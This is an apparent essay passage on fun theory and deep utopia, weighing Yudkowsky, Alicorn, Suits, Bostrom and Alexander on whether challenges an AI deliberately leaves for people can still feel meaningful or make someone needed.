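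Yudkowsky worries more about offers that a person must refuse every time. Among the examples in his post "Devil's Offers", according to LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2008 Articles Summaries*, is a cheap escape into permanent virtual reality. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests putting such things behind difficult locks, so that anyone able to reach them will probably understand them. The options would still exist, but people wouldn't constantly have them in view.

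### Alicorn's objection

If visible shortcuts do harm, somebody has to hide or remove them. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, the LessWrong writer Alicorn (2012) objected to this on behalf of people who don't share Yudkowsky's tastes. She hates surprises, and she responded with a scream to his law that the future should hold pleasant ones. Her reaction doesn't prove that the law is wrong for other people. But as another commenter observed, people who are unusual in some way aren't rare, and each of the laws might horrify somebody.

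She made the same complaint about living by your own strength. She might want to play the flute now and not whittle one until her seventeenth century of life. She planned to try making butter some day, but was glad she didn't have to make it whenever she wanted scrambled eggs. She didn't mind others doing everything themselves, but she didn't want anyone to enforce it.

Alicorn also thought that help withheld on purpose feels different from help that doesn't exist. Unless the designers deceive people, everyone will know that it is "somebody's fault" they can't have something. A person stuck on a problem that an AI could solve will resent being made to work at it, as Alicorn resented busywork at school. Even a pupil who knows that an exercise is good for them can see that the teacher has the answers. One commenter went further and compared leaving people ignorant so that they would appreciate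 knowledge to leaving them ill so that they would appreciate health.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied that he read Yudkowsky's sequence as teaching people to notice flaws in proposed utopias, and that its laws were never rules for an AI to enforce. He argued that any simple set of rules would produce a list of complaints like Alicorn's, so people should give an AI a way to work out what the rules should be instead of writing them in by hand.

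Yudkowsky had said much the same earlier in December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and did things on his behalf. He pictures a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and finally vanishing when nobody needs it. But he considers himself "barred" from programming this picture into a Friendly AI. Under his proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an AI would work out what views the human species might settle on after full reflection. It would then replace its own code with whatever those views most coherently support.

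Robin Hanson replied that a preference for such a procedure is still Yudkowsky's preference, and that many people would see imposing it on them as an act of war. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, because volunteering to divide a pie equally is different from seizing it.

Nesov's reply answers the charge that Yudkowsky is imposing his own tastes, but it does less to address Alicorn's resentment. If the procedure determined that people should whittle their own flutes, she would still have no flute because an AI would refuse to give her one. Her best hope is that a good procedure would account for differences between people and wouldn't produce that result for everyone.

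### Chosen and imposed limits

A commenter proposed that people in a utopia should be free to limit their own powers temporarily, but that the utopia should never impose limits on them. For example, you could switch off your anti-gravity device to climb a mountain, knowing that you could switch it back on in an instant. Alicorn agreed, and the proposal fully meets her objection, because a climber who chose the difficulty has nobody else to blame for it. But the device is also an example of Yudkowsky's corridor, because the climber can switch it back on at any point before the summit.

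A limit that people choose in advance and can't immediately undo avoids some of this. Yudkowsky sets one when he orders dessert quickly, then closes the menu and puts it away. The climber could ask an AI to lock the device until morning. If she asks for it at noon and the AI refuses, it is carrying out her own decision. But the AI might also have to judge whether she is tired or in danger, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The lock would therefore need exceptions, and each one would make it a little easier to get around.

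Private limits also can't protect every challenge. A mathematician can promise never to ask an AI for a proof, but if a neighbour asks for one and publishes it, the problem is no longer open for either of them. Only a limit that also binds the neighbour would keep it open, and the neighbour may feel about proofs as Alicorn feels about flutes. They could live in separate communities with different rules, but one of Alicorn's readers noted that somebody would still need a rule for deciding which local rules apply to whom. A reader of *Free to Optimize* wanted to be able to leave the game sometimes and rest somewhere easier, because people can despair. That reader also asked for "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme devised by an AI.

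## Does a challenge still matter if it was left on purpose?

Suppose the mathematician's neighbours all agree to leave her problem alone, and she spends a year on it. An AI could solve it in a morning but leaves it for her, much as a parent leaves the last piece of a jigsaw for a child. The effort is hers, she may well fail, and nobody has chosen the outcome, so her challenge meets every condition Yudkowsky sets at the end of "High Challenge". But anyone who wanted the proof could have had it a year earlier by asking the AI. If leaving the problem for her spoils the achievement, Yudkowsky's conditions are incomplete.

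One early reader of the essay asked why anyone needs a destination if the fun is in the journey. The reader suggested that AIs could achieve the goals that really matter while people enjoy themselves, for example by baking fruitcakes. Another reader saw nothing wrong with wasting effort as long as the important work got done anyway. This arrangement suits someone who bakes for the pleasure of mixing and tasting much better than someone who bakes to feed hungry guests, because the AI has already fed them.

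A commenter who read the essay in 2025 agreed with its conclusions, though not its arguments, and found the conclusions familiar from self-help books. But self-help authors write for readers who have to face challenges anyway.

### Obstacles nobody has to face

*The Grasshopper* (1978), by the philosopher Bernard Suits, contains a well-known defence of unnecessary difficulty. Suits defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a game has a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, and rules that forbid more efficient ways of reaching it. Players accept those rules because they make the game possible. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. Carrying it there would be quicker, but the rules forbid it, and golfers accept this because they want to play golf.

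For Suits, an obstacle that nobody has to face can be what a player wants. He even claimed that games would fill a utopia. He imagined machines that read people's thoughts and supply any material thing they wish for. Someone there who mends a kitchen sink could have wished for a working one instead, so mending it is a game. By the same reasoning, building a house, scientific research and philosophy are games too.

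*Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) draws on Suits's lesser-known and unpublished writings as well as the book. One early example bears directly on staged challenges. J. B. Lovegold, a businessman, realises that for over a year he has kept a weaker competitor, N. Croach, in business because he enjoys the competition more than he would enjoy the extra profit. Lovegold has been playing a game without knowing it. Suits thought a player who discovered this would be either chagrined or delighted, depending on what he thought of games, and would then either stop or play better.

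Croach might be more upset by the discovery. He presumably believes that his own work keeps his firm in business, and he never agreed to play Lovegold's game. Suits's definition can help justify a difficulty that people accept for the sake of the activity, but not one faced by someone who mistakes another person's restraint for their own success.

### Would there be enough games?

Yorke doubts that anyone can make sense of Suits's utopia. Suits feared that its inhabitants would face an "endless and endlessly boring summer", and urged people to start designing wonderful new games for them now. Yorke infers from this urgency that Suits did not expect mending sinks to be enough. But Suits never described the new games, so Yorke tries to find them by elimination. Yorke rules out boxing because nobody in this utopia can come to harm, and Diplomacy because it requires players to lie. Noughts and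 crosses has a known solution, snakes and ladders is pure luck, and people with unlimited time would exhaust even chess. Yorke concludes that we cannot know what the remaining games are, and so have no good reason to call a life of playing them ideal.

One philosopher set out Yorke's argument premise by premise and thought its standards were too strict. Good enough medicine could make a boxer's injuries reversible. A bluff in Diplomacy isn't a lie, because the players don't expect one another to tell the truth. And a game that eventually becomes boring is no great loss if people can move on to another. In *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, Rust also argues against Yorke's scepticism.

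The replies about harm and boredom seem right. Yorke himself keeps a weaker version of Suits's idea, as an ideal to guide game design, which may explain why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Sport* list him among its supporters. But a good supply of games won't help a plumber who mends the sink well, enjoys the job, and still wishes that somebody had needed it. Suits would have little patience with that wish. He thought people work so that they won't have to, so he would see it as close to wishing that other people's sinks would break.

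### When leisure loses its point too

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, takes the plumber's wish more seriously. His "solved world" is one in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can redesign human nature. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines take people's jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which many hobbies lose their practical point as well. People without jobs could still exercise to get fit, but in a solved world tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept.

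In the podcast interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and these demands give their days structure. One replacement he suggests is "artificial purpose", which works like Suits's golf. You adopt a goal that includes a ban on shortcuts, so asking an AI for the result would not achieve it.

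Bostrom accepts that some people will find such goals fake, and he looks for more natural ones in what people want from one another. If Tom cares about what Ruth wants, and Ruth wants him to do something himself, no machine can do it for him. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, gave the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a good one, but the couple may be disappointed that their friend put no thought into it. Bostrom thinks many traditions work the same way, since a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept those rituals up.

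Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, reads *Deep Utopia* as suggesting activities for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Those who object only to artificial bliss can spend their time appreciating art. Those who want a chance of failure can climb Everest, and nanobots that could carry them up would no more spoil the climb than helicopters do today. For those who want to make a difference to somebody, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber saves the first person from sadness. Alexander finds this solution "a little gimmicky".

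He is right about the pledge, but the same complaint doesn't apply to the wedding speech. If you wanted to end the other person's sadness, you could ask them to withdraw the pledge, which is much easier than climbing Everest. Asking the couple to stop wanting a speech from you would not give them what they wanted. They also already had the wish, rather than inventing it to keep you busy. People who care about each other have plenty of wishes like this without anyone staging a challenge. But these wishes will last only as long as people keep preferring one another's efforts. A friend of Greenberg's still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, and he wondered whether that would be true a year later.

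### Skill, rivalry and being needed

People can still get much of what they get from games and crafts when an AI could do the same thing but holds back. They still play chess decades after computers began beating world champions. A violinist who has mastered a hard piece can play it no matter what a machine can do, and a runner needs rivals of about the same speed, which is possible even though cars are faster.

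Alexander is less confident about sport. He says that if scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much they would lift in a year. The winner might then be whoever had not missed a training session for a funeral. Perfect prediction would threaten the excitement of sport even if AIs did everything they could and did not deliberately leave any tasks for people.

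Being needed is harder to preserve. The LessWrong writer who thought that studying in a solved world would be masochism also considered leaving people "a preserve of unexplored math or unresolved evil". For someone who wants to be useful, the writer argued, this defeats the purpose, because help isn't practical if you had to ask for the danger to be left in place. A little arithmetic shows why. Write A for how well things go with your help, and B for how well they go without it. The difference you make is

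A − B

If an AI will step in whenever you fail, the outcome is the same whether you succeed or fail, so you make no difference however hard you try. If the AI will stay out, you can make a large difference, but only because it has allowed the outcome of failure to be bad. That does little harm in golf, where a missed putt hurts nobody. In a rescue at sea, somebody drowns if you swim too slowly. A rescue that an AI has left for you is therefore either unnecessary or cruel. Yudkowsky could hardly choose the cruel version, since he would give up twenty years of research for a cancer cure.

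In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky pointed out that in a good future you might never be able to save a loved one's life, because they would never be in danger. To help them, you would need to find something they badly wanted and couldn't get alone. He suggested moving the stakes into social games, so that you might help your partner conquer a kingdom in *EverQuest*.

For this to feel like real help, your partner has to mind losing. Yudkowsky saw two options. People could keep a limited amount of unhappiness, or they could change their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as saving them from disaster. In one version of the first option, which he called "managed unhappiness", your partner would be unhappy about not having the kingdom only if a predictive extension of their mind foresaw that they would conquer it one day, perhaps a very long time later.

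Yudkowsky was uneasy about this too. If your partner could switch the unhappiness off, you might feel that you were "solving an artificial problem". This challenge has the same weakness as the pledge, because using the switch would be quicker than conquering the kingdom. He was inclined to remove the feeling that a problem is real only if nobody can avoid it, but that would end the complaint by changing the person who makes it.

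Yudkowsky was more cautious about simulated rescues. A player could forget that the danger was simulated, but it is unclear whether someone who has lost those memories is still the person who consented. A player could also keep the memories but be made just as desperate to save a character they knew was a puppet, which he thought might be self-delusion. He wrote that he would not mind altruism becoming rare, as long as everyone got to perform at least one altruistic act.

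Alexander prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly: zones without utopia's machines, where a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. A companion who pulled the climber out would really have saved a life. Leaving the danger in place is also less cruel because the climbers chose it. But Alexander asks what happens when a dying climber shouts that they regret the choice. If the machines come, rescue was available all along, and if they don't, they let someone die over a promise that person no longer wants to keep.

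Another LessWrong reader imagined a milder arrangement, in which an AI puts guardrails on the world so that people don't die but can still struggle to do things by themselves. The reader had once seen no point in a utopia where they would have everything they wanted. Yudkowsky's Fun Theory posts didn't change their mind, because they couldn't yet conceive of a superintelligence that would not help. His paper on Coherent Extrapolated Volition did. Much would still be difficult in a world with these guardrails, but nobody could save a friend's life, because the AI would already prevent deaths.

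### Can anyone still be first?

The LessWrong writer who dismissed the preserve of unexplored mathematics thought that discovery would suffer as well, since a finding isn't a pioneering one "if the AI had to carefully avoid spoiling it for you". I think it still can be, unless the AI has already worked out the proof and hidden it, in which case the mathematician is second. If the AI has never looked, she is first, and by the end of the year she knows something that no person or machine knew before, like an explorer who lands on an island that a satellite could have photographed but never did. She is first even though the world could have had the proof without her.

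However, people have to agree to leave a problem alone before it is solved. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A mathematician can still enjoy working out one of those proofs for herself, but no later agreement among her neighbours can make her the first to find it.

Someone replied to the LessWrong writer that religious people have long faced a similar problem. They believe God could do everything better than they can but has left them tasks, and they find meaning in those tasks. People who lose their faith often still find life meaningful, so perhaps everyone will adapt to powerful AI. This is a hopeful sign for how people will feel, but believers usually think God wants *them* to do the task, which makes it rather like the wedding speech. If an AI leaves a task undone only because people want something to do, that gives them no further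 reason to do it.

In a bolder reply, another person expected to become one of the superhuman minds and study things nobody had yet discovered, so no greater mind would be leaving problems unsolved for their sake. This answer works only for people who are willing to change that much and can keep up with the most capable minds.

An economist who reviewed *Deep Utopia* doubted that people in such a future would have values much like Bostrom's. The reviewer thought the book was about the wishes of left-leaning academics in rich countries and offered little to people who care about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. The wish to be needed might fade, as some of those older ambitions have. But people can stop wanting something that was good for them, so they might still have lost something valuable.

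Bostrom's main answer is that a life can be good, and perhaps even meaningful, without being useful. Hammerton contrasts this with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that already exist. He also thinks that great pleasure and beauty might make up for some lost meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh them against each other, so it's unclear whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

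Alexander observes that most people don't make a unique contribution to the world even now. They mostly just get by, which he says they could also do in utopia, in constant bliss. But people can be needed without changing the world. A father who sits up all night with his feverish child has no doubt that the child needs him. In a solved world, a machine could cure the fever while he slept, so the child wouldn't need him to stay up.
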